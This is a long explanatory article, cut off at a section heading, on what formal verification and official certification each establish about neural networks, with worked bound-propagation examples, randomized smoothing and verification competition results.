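# Verified AI and certifiable AI: what formal proof and official approval each establish about learned systems

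## What do "verified" and "certified" mean?

Verified AI is the goal of building AI systems whose correct behaviour can be proved mathematically. The idea comes from formal methods, a branch of computer science whose techniques engineers routinely use to design integrated circuits. Certifiable AI is AI designed and documented so that an independent body can judge it against stated requirements and approve it if it meets them. This idea comes from regulated industries such as aviation, where an authority must approve an aircraft design before aircraft of that type may carry passengers.

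Formal verification and official certification were both developed for systems that people designed part by part, and neither is well suited to systems that learn their behaviour from data. Engineers, regulators and machine-learning researchers also use "verified" and "certified" to mean quite different things. A system can have a proof or a certificate without having the other. A proof shows that a mathematical statement holds for a mathematical description of the system, while a certificate is a statement that an organisation issues and is accountable for.

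### How a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a camera image. Each node in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

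*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives a network small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs feed a single node with weights 1 and −1. That node feeds two more, with weights −2 and 1, and the output is the first node's value plus twice the second's. All biases are zero. For inputs 2 and 1, the single node computes 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. The next two nodes give ReLU(−2) = 0 and ReLU(1) = 1, so the output is 0 + 2·1 = 2.

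A useful network has far more weights, and training sets them. A program shows the network examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times. Engineers write the training program and choose the data and the network's layout, but they never write a rule such as "brake if there is a person ahead". The network's equivalent of that rule is spread across the weights, so a reviewer has no line of code to read and approve. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training in this way.

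In a hypothetical emergency braking system for a car, a camera sends images to a neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian in the lane. When the score passes 0.5, an ordinary program of a few dozen lines applies the brakes. A reviewer can read that program but must judge the network from its weights, its training data and its observed behavior.

### A question with three inputs

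Formal verification means using mathematical methods to prove or disprove that a model of a system satisfies a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and a property, Φ. A program called the verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E and outputs "yes" or "no". A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ. Some tools also supply a proof with a "yes".

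For the brake, S contains the detector, the braking program and the equations for how the car slows down. E describes how pedestrians may move, how much grip the road may give and which images can reach the camera. Φ might be that the car never touches a pedestrian who steps into the lane at least 25 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 40 km/h or less.

Whether Φ holds depends heavily on E. Suppose the brakes take half a second to respond and that, under E, the road always gives enough grip to slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. From 40 km/h the car then stops in about 14 metres, and Φ holds as long as the detector fires at once. If E also includes ice, on which the car loses only 1 metre per second every second, the stopping distance grows to about 67 metres and Φ fails, even though the car and the property are unchanged. The detector is harder to deal with, because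 E must also define which images count as images of a pedestrian, and that definition is difficult to write.

Seshia and his co-authors define verified AI as the goal of designing systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" with respect to mathematically specified requirements. Their abstract uses the stricter phrase "provably correct", whereas "ideally" allows for systems that nobody has completely proved correct. Both versions describe a goal, so "verified AI" refers to a research programme rather than a status given to a product. Seshia and his colleagues also use "formal verification" to include simulation that searches for violations of a formal specification but isn't guaranteed to find them all, which they note is also called "semi-formal" verification. The stricter usage reserves "formal verification" for methods that prove or refute that a system meets its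 specification.

Most tools for neural networks answer a narrower question than the one about the brake. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a yearly contest in which each task consists of a network, a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition on its outputs and a time limit. Here S is only the network, and E is only the precondition. A tool can show that the property holds, find a counterexample, or run out of time and report "unknown". The organisers award ten points for a correct answer of either kind, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen correct ones, which suggests that the organisers consider an error much worse than an "unknown".

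The small network shows what a proof adds to a trial run. The question is whether its output can ever be −1 or less when both inputs are between 1 and 2. The trial with inputs 2 and 1 gave an output of 2, but it checked only one of infinitely many input pairs. A proof covers them all. ReLU keeps two values from being negative, and the output is their sum with positive weights, so it cannot fall below zero. Proofs for larger networks use the same kind of reasoning but are much longer.

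### Verification and validation among engineers

An engineer at a brake supplier who says "we have verified the detector" is probably using the word in a different sense, the one from quality management. The entry *verification* (2024) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, takes its definition from the quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The evidence may come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. A mathematical proof and a colleague's signed check of the drawings would both qualify.

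Validation concerns a system's intended use. Electropedia's entry *validation* (2024) explains it as gaining confidence that the correct system was built, whereas verification gives confidence that the system was built correctly. Validation can take place under real or simulated conditions of use. If the brake's specification covers only people on foot, a team can verify that the brake meets it and still learn in validation that the brake does not respond to wheelchair users. The engineers' association IEEE treats verification and validation together in its standard 1012-2024. According to the summary in IEEE (2025), they include analysis, evaluation, review, inspection, assessment and testing.

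Even standards bodies define "verification" differently. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the vocabulary for certification, defines verification as confirming that something is truthful and validation as confirming that it is plausible for an intended use. Its notes apply verification to claims about results already obtained and validation to claims about a future use. In this sense, a supplier's report that the detector found 99 per cent of pedestrians last March would need verification, and the supplier's forecast for next winter would need validation. Because definitions vary this much, a reader learns very little from the word "verified" without also knowing the method used and the requirement checked.

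Testing is narrower. ISO/IEC defines it as the determination of one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. For example, an engineer runs the brake on a track, or the detector on stored images, and records what happens. Evaluation is a looser term for judging how good a system is, and in machine learning it usually means scoring a model on data it did not see in training. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues class the usual scores, such as accuracy, as empirical measures that offer no formal guarantee. A detector that finds 9,990 of 10,000 pedestrians has a miss rate of 0.1 per cent on those images. That figure is useful, but it cannot be used to predict which pedestrian the detector will miss next.

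Each of these activities requires a statement of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a learned component, this is called the operational design domain. The brake's might be speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and roads free of ice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain of the learned part inside it. Since EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to write these down, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes using tables with a fixed language. The operational design domain should match the E of a proof, but nothing forces it to. If the domain includes rain and E contains only dry roads, the proof does not cover braking in rain, though people relying on the brake may assume it does.

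### Who certifies, and what

ISO/IEC defines certification as "third-party attestation". Attestation means issuing a statement that an object has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. People issue the statement after they gather samples and documents, test, inspect or audit, review what they found, and reach a decision. A third party is independent of whoever provides the object and has no interest in it as a user. The requirements can be detailed or general, so a certificate's value depends heavily on what they were.

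A statement issued by the maker is a declaration. Hiring an outside consultant does not change this, because under the standard, work that the maker controls is still the maker's own. European aviation law, as reproduced in EASA's *Subject matter and objectives* (2018), mentions declarations alongside certificates and aims to have both recognised throughout the Union. A declaration can be true, but it has not been checked by someone independent of the maker who has the power to refuse it.

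Public authorities don't fit neatly into this scheme. ISO/IEC lists regulators that enforce product law for consumers and the public as examples of second parties, meaning parties with a user's interest, and it has no term for an attestation by a second party. On a strict reading, some official approvals would therefore not count as "certification", although aviation law uses the word for them. Both usages require the deciding body to be independent of the maker, which is the condition that matters most here.

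A certificate can cover a product, a process or an organisation. Aircraft are the clearest example of a certified product. Under European law, an aircraft's design "shall be issued with a type certificate" (EASA, *Airworthiness and environmental protection*, 2018), and changes to that design need certification too. ISO/IEC 17067 covers certification schemes for products, processes and services, all of which ISO/IEC (2013) describes as third-party work. For the brake, a process certificate might attest that the supplier labels its images by a stated procedure. Organisations most often seek a certificate for their management, typically against ISO 9001, which sets requirements for a quality management system. The companion standard ISO 9000 only supplies the vocabulary and involves no certification (ISO, 2026).

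These objects are easy to confuse. A supplier with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown an auditor that it manages quality in an orderly way, but the certificate does not show whether the supplier's detector picks up a pedestrian at dusk.

A certificate applies only to a stated scope. After issuing it, the certifier can keep checking the certified object (surveillance), restrict the certificate temporarily (suspension) or revoke it (withdrawal). A statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee. Certifiers may themselves need accreditation, in which a third party attests that they are competent and impartial.

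### Certified without a certifier

Machine-learning researchers also use "certification" where no authority is involved. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) remark that communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. They define a certificate as a distance by which an input can change without changing the network's answer. They stress that this certified robustness, a proved bound on the effect of small disturbances, shows that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct. If the brake's detector confidently mistakes a pedestrian for empty road, a certificate of this kind guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every sufficiently similar image. *When to Trust AI* (2023) uses "certification" more broadly still, presenting formal verification as the main part of "certification for neural networks".

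A proof certificate is a file in which a verifier records its reasoning so that a separate, simpler program, the proof checker, can check each step. Verifiers are complicated programs that may contain bugs and usually round numbers as they calculate. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such test when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists. Isac and colleagues therefore work with verifiers that produce proof certificates. A certificate is evidence that the verifier reasoned correctly, but not that it was asked to verify the right property. Since users must now trust the checker, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls for checkers that ideally have a proof of their own soundness.

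*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows how confusing the two words can become. The researchers examined an existing program that labels individual outputs "certified robust", and exploited a bug in it by rescaling the weights of a digit-reading network. The program then reported that the network classified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images both correctly and robustly. For 8,682 of the images it had called robust, the researchers produced a disturbance within the supposedly safe distance that changed the network's answer. They then wrote a replacement and formally verified its code. The replacement is a verified certifier that issues certified outputs, although no certification body was involved.

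"Certifiable" has the same two meanings. Brau and colleagues call a classifier certifiable if some program can compute a safe distance for its inputs, and they note that a network may be robust even when there is no way to prove it. In regulated engineering, a system is certifiable if its makers can produce the evidence that a certifier requires. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, explains that this is unresolved in aviation because the existing framework assumes that developers work from requirements, whereas a learned system's behaviour comes from data. EASA is therefore drawing up objectives for developers. Central to these is learning assurance, the planned activities meant to show that errors in data and training have been found and corrected. A certifiable system may still fail its assessment, or never undergo one. A brake may also be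 safe but impossible to certify because its makers kept no record of which images trained it.

### One brake, four questions

Suppose the brake stops the car for a dummy in all 200 runs on a test track. A verifier then finds a counterexample that never occurred on the track, in which a pedestrian stands in front of a low sun and the detector's score stays at 0.48. The engineers retrain the detector and obtain a proof of Φ. In a city trial, the car now brakes sharply for people waiting at the kerb, and the cars behind nearly hit it. The proof didn't rule this out because Φ covered only collisions with pedestrians, not needless stops. The engineers fix this too, but the certifier still refuses approval because the documents describe the detector as it was before the last round of training. These results don't contradict each other, because the track test, the proof, the city trial and the certifier's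 review each check something different.

| | Testing | Formal verification | Validation | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question about the brake** | How did it perform in the runs that engineers tried? | Can any situation within E make it violate Φ? | Does it protect people on the roads where drivers will use it? | Does the evidence show that it meets the stated requirements for this use? |
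| **Object** | The detector or the car, physical or simulated | A mathematical model of the system and its environment | The system in its intended use, including the choice of specification | A product, a process or an organisation |
| **Evidence** | Recorded results | A proof or a counterexample | Trials in real or simulated use, set against users' needs | Test results, analyses, reviews and sometimes proofs, often tied together in a structured argument called a safety case |
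| **Who decides** | The tester, against an agreed pass mark | The verifier, with a proof checker where one exists | The maker, often with customers or users | A body independent of the maker |
| **What the result covers** | The cases tried; anything beyond them is inference | Every case inside the model and none outside it | The intended use, as far as the trials represent it | The scope stated on the certificate, while it remains valid |

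## How is a property of a neural network proved?

For a verifier, a neural network is a function f that turns a list of numbers x into another list of numbers f(x). An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to show that

> for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

In the competition tasks, X is the precondition and Y is the postcondition. Dolcetti and colleagues explain that most methods combine the network with the negation of the property and search for a counterexample, which here is an input x in X whose output falls outside Y. If the tool shows that none exists, the property holds.

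One of the commonest properties is local robustness. Take one particular input x₀, such as a stored photograph, and let c be the class that the network assigns to it. The network computes a score for each class and picks the highest. It is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

> f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 2/255 lets every pixel change by up to two steps at once. For the emergency brake, the engineers could take one photograph of a pedestrian and ask whether the detector's score stays above 0.5 for all such variations. The property is "local" because a proof covers only this photograph and those variations.

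Other properties have the same form. In one competition benchmark, a network estimates an aircraft part's remaining life, and the estimate must stay within an expected range for given sensor readings. Monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output, is more awkward because it compares two runs of the same network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's standard file format could not express properties that apply one network several times until a new version was released in 2026.

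### Three bounds for one small network

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the main methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and it computes

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property is that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval propagation takes the least computation of these methods. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, layer by layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the verifier reports "unknown".

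The bound of 4 is correct but loose. The first unit reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and the second only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, so no input brings both units to 2. The intervals give each unit's range separately and don't capture that both units depend on the same x₂.

A linear relaxation keeps that dependence by bounding each ReLU from above with a straight line. If the number z entering a ReLU lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2 this is z/2 + 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. When the verifier adds the two, x₂ cancels and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still too loose to prove the property.

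The remaining error comes from the bend in the ReLU at zero. The ReLU is a straight line on either side of the bend, so the verifier can split the problem by the signs of the two sums and calculate the output exactly in each case. If both sums are positive, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that sum, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y = 0. The output therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the property, and it reaches 2 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

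### Bounds for deeper networks

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, extends the calculation with straight lines to networks of any depth. Its method, called linear bound propagation, starts at the output and replaces the ReLUs with lines, one layer at a time, until the bound depends only on the inputs. To draw the lines, CROWN first needs limits l and u for every unit, which it can compute in the same way.

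A lower bound requires a line below the ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, but the choice of α affects how tight the bound is. In the example, setting α = 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only that y ≥ −2, while setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. In deeper networks with negative weights, the upper bounds also depend on these slopes. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound.

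Other tools pass a geometric shape through the network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a verifier called CORA, which works with zonotopes, shapes with a centre and a set of directions in which points may deviate from it by a limited amount. A zonotope passes through a linear layer without error. For a nonlinear layer, the tool uses a linear approximation and adds an interval for its error. In the example, this places y between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as the one from the lines, and the lower limit is worse than the one from the intervals.

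All these methods overestimate the set of possible outputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that, for this to be safe, the shape after each step must contain every true output of that step. The last shape then contains every true output of the network, so if the whole shape satisfies the property, the network does too. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and by this reasoning intervals, lines and zonotopes are all sound. But they are not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The bound of 3 does neither, since it leaves open whether any input takes y above 2.5.

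### Constraint solving and branch and bound

Katz and colleagues presented an early complete method in *Reluplex* (2017) and tested it on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to systems that also contain ReLUs. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows values for a ReLU's input and output that violate the ReLU function, then corrects them.

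For the small network, the solver would look for values that make y greater than 2.5. The linear equations alone allow x₁ = x₂ = 0 with h₁ = h₂ = 1.3, which gives y = 2.6. But the sum entering each ReLU is then 0, so the ReLU must output 0, not 1.3. The solver can try to repair this by raising both sums to 1.3, but the two sums add up to 2x₁, so x₁ would have to be 1.3, which is outside its range. If repairs keep failing, the solver splits a ReLU into its flat and rising pieces and treats each as a separate linear problem. Here no case has a solution, so the property holds. Reluplex is practical because it often needs few of these splits.

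Mixed-integer programming is another complete method. It gives each ReLU an extra variable that must be 0 or 1, depending on which piece applies, and passes the resulting equations to a general optimisation program.

The leading tools use branch and bound, which alternates between splitting and cheap bounds. In the example the first bound is 3, so the verifier splits on the first unit:

- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2. This branch is finished, and the verifier never has to split the second unit.
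- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. The line for h₂ then gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits this branch on the second unit, and both halves come out at 2 or less.

The proof needs three cases instead of four. The saving is much larger in a network with thousands of units, where closing a branch early removes every combination of the units that the verifier has not yet split.

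A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₂ into quarters, the linear bound falls to 2.4 in the two outer quarters and 2.3 in the two inner ones, which again proves the property. This works well for networks with few inputs, but an image has thousands, and halving one pixel's range barely changes the bound. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

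α,β-CROWN runs CROWN's bounds inside branch and bound on graphics processors. The β refers to extra terms that include a branch's conditions, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, in the bound. The example did not need these terms, but larger networks often do. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU pieces leads to a contradiction, the tool records it and skips every later case that contains the same combination.

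| Method | Upper bound on y | Answer to "is y ≤ 2.5?" | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Linear bound propagation (CROWN) | 3 | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Constraint solving (Reluplex) | Not needed | Proved | Yes | Yes |
| Branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | 2 | Proved | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns describe the methods in theory, ignoring rounding errors and software bugs. Completeness also depends on the ReLU. A ReLU network has a finite number of straight pieces, so splitting eventually ends. Networks with curved functions have no such pieces, so a verifier may keep splitting without reaching an answer.

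### Why the exact problem is hard

Deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a quick check can confirm a "yes". Here, the check is to run the network on the counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

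Katz and colleagues showed that verification is this hard by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false, which happens only when a and b are false and c is true, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, the sum of their outputs is the number of false clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 have no meaning in the formula, so the specification excludes them by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each input x, which is true at 0 and 1 but not in between. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output zero would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

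Every known complete method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. With n ReLUs to split, there can be 2ⁿ cases. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 units each, so there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases for each network.

Real problems are rarely that bad, because many ReLUs need no splitting. If the bounds show that the number entering a unit is positive for every x in X, or negative for every x in X, the unit is stable, meaning it is linear over X. Verification time depends heavily on the number of unstable units, which depends on the size of X as well as the size of the network. The benchmark Relusplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

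Better bounds have also made checks much faster in practice. The original checks of the collision-avoidance networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 of these tasks within a limit of 116 seconds each. Four tools also solved all 100 tasks in a benchmark of 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables. These tasks are much easier than the worst case, which still exists.

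### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter avoid the search through cases in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They use the network f to build a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs f on them all and returns the most frequent answer. The noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

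Suppose that f answers A on at least a fraction p_A of all noisy copies, and any other given class on at most a fraction p_B. The answer of g then stays A for every change to x whose Euclidean length is less than

> R = (σ/2) · (Q(p_A) − Q(p_B)),

where Q(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler version is R = σ · Q(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Q is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

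The formula holds because a small change to x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case, all the points where f doesn't output A lie behind a flat boundary, and the cloud moves straight towards it. Even then, after a shift of length r, the share of copies for which f outputs A is at least the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Q(p_A) − r/σ. That probability drops to one half when r = σ · Q(p_A). The argument doesn't depend on how f works, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

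Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimate it. They run f on 100,000 noisy copies of an image and calculate a lower bound for p_A that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. The number of copies limits the radius they can certify. If f gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the radius is about 3.8σ. If they use only 1,000 copies and f gives the same answer for all of them, it is about 2.5σ.

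This makes the guarantee statistical. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample, so as many as ten in 10,000 could be wrong on average. The guarantee also applies only to g. The original network, f, may still change its answer after a tiny disturbance, so a manufacturer that certifies g and then installs f has no guarantee. Installing g means running f many times for each decision, which would be a serious burden for a car that must react to every camera image.

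### How much robustness can researchers certify?

Researchers report their results as certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's label is correct and certified at a given radius. Cohen and his co-authors reached 49 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input, a change of that size alters each number by only about a third of one brightness step.

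Networks with deterministic proofs are smaller and usually come from certified training, which penalises a network for its computed worst-case error as well as its ordinary error. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six recent networks that their makers describe as state of the art. The makers ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet of somewhat larger ones in 200. Four of the six networks were:

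| Images and radius ε | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training for the larger radius reduces accuracy on unchanged images. The third network gets only 57 per cent of them right, compared with almost 84 per cent for the first. A car maker would probably not accept that loss for protection against changes of eight brightness steps.

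The undecided images also make the first two rows hard to compare. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If each network were robust on all its undecided images, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard one 72.62 per cent. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

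### The state of the art in competition

The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives the best overview of what verifiers can do. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is a set of related tasks whose time limits normally total at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional score, so a benchmark with 12 tasks counts as much as one with 1,080. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

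*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed the evaluation. The main track had 2,699 tasks across 16 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of them, and NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. Of the 124 tasks that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 123 came from three benchmarks of image classifiers.

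The 2026 competition had 13 tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 94 per cent of the tasks with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had solved 95 per cent in 2025, but the main track now included harder benchmarks. On classifiers for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it solved 160 of 200 tasks, up from 129 in 2025.

Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 tasks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

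The results for α,β-CROWN in 2026 show where the difficulty lies:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
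| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its tasks in both years. Some of those tasks let only a single pixel change, which leaves most ReLUs stable, so the result doesn't show that networks of this size are now easy to verify. The CIFAR-100 networks are at least about 40 times smaller, yet a fifth of their tasks remain open. Their benchmark lets the whole image vary and excludes every image that plain CROWN could already handle.

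SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that never splits, gives a sense of how much splitting contributes. It first looks for a counterexample by following the network's slope towards a violation, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. So simple search finds most of the violations, but most of the proofs need something stronger than bounds alone. The gap would be smaller if several benchmarks hadn't excluded the tasks that plain bounds can solve.

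The competition also shows that a careful search that finds no violation can be very weak evidence that none exists. SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most extreme outputs by local search and treats the result as the network's range. Its author describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it reported that 795 of the 1,080 sentence-classification properties held. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080, so at most 433 can have held, and at least 362 of SobolBox's reports were false.

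### Transformers

The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers, yet more than a third of their tasks remain open. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain attention layers. A layer in an ordinary ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas an attention layer multiplies numbers that both depend on the input and passes some of the products through softmax, a function built from exponentials. A verifier must enclose these curved functions between straight lines, and each enclosure adds error that later layers can magnify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) is a recent attempt to tighten these enclosures.

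In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while the winner reported 123. ACT's result needs caution because its proofs are supported only by the fact that no other tool has refuted them. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

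*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers larger transformers, up to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's highest-scoring next token, out of 50,257, stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The method approximates the model by its derivatives and applies a safety factor to cover the error. With a factor of 1.5, it confirmed this for 54 per cent of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002, but some of its confirmations were false. A factor of 2 lowered the rate to 40 per cent and produced no false confirmations in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The choice of 2 rests on these tests, not on a proof, so the method is not strictly sound.

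## What does a proof about a learned component leave unproved?

Even if a verifier correctly proves a property of the brake's detector, the car can still hit a pedestrian. The engineers may have stated the wrong property, proved it for the wrong images, or assumed a road unlike the real ones. The car as a whole may fail even though the detector works, and the chip in the car may not compute exactly what the verifier analysed. Researchers have a response to each problem, but most responses introduce a new assumption.

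### A requirement that nobody can write down

To use "the detector detects every pedestrian" as a postcondition, engineers would need a formula that correctly determines from any image's pixel values whether it shows a pedestrian. Such a formula would make the network largely unnecessary. Seshia and his colleagues consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formally define each kind of road user. They add that the problem doesn't come from deep learning, since a detector written by hand would lack a formal specification too.

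Machine-learning engineers use labelled data instead. People mark the pedestrians in a collection of images, and the collection serves as the specification. But it defines the right answer only for the images it contains. Seshia and his colleagues give the example of a camera image with 1000 × 600 pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels. The number of possible images has more than four million digits. Most of them are meaningless noise, but they also include the photographs the camera will take in the future, which nobody has labelled. A proof that the network agrees with the labels is also of little use if the labels are wrong or come from only a few sunny cities.

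The best reply is to specify how the car must behave, then derive what the detector must do to ensure that behavior. Seshia and his colleagues develop this approach for an emergency brake much like the one here. Their system-level property is that the car keeps a minimum distance from any object while it moves. Engineers can write this property using only positions and speeds, without mentioning pixels.

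For the hypothetical brake, Φ covers a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The car needs about 14 metres to stop, so it can travel almost 11 metres, which takes 0.95 seconds, before it must start braking. If the camera takes ten images a second and the car keeps braking once it has started, the detector can miss the pedestrian in eight images in a row and Φ still holds, as long as it detects them in the ninth. This is a far weaker requirement than detecting every pedestrian in every image.

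Working backwards also narrows the search for dangerous errors. Engineers can analyse the car once with a perfect detector and once with a detector that never detects anything. In situations where the car does equally well with both, the detector's answer makes no difference, so engineers need to search only the other situations for images that fool the network.

The derived requirement still refers to images of a pedestrian, so "pedestrian" remains undefined. A simulator avoids this problem because it places the pedestrian in the scene before drawing the image, so the correct answer for each image is already known. The simulator's library of human figures then defines "pedestrian", and the specification leaves out wheelchair users if nobody modelled them.

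Some requirements also fit poorly into a yes-or-no property. Drivers want few missed pedestrians and few needless stops, but a detector that reduces one usually increases the other. Seshia and his colleagues suggest combining strict rules with numerical scores, for instance in a rulebook that ranks avoiding a collision above comfort.

### Images that nobody sampled

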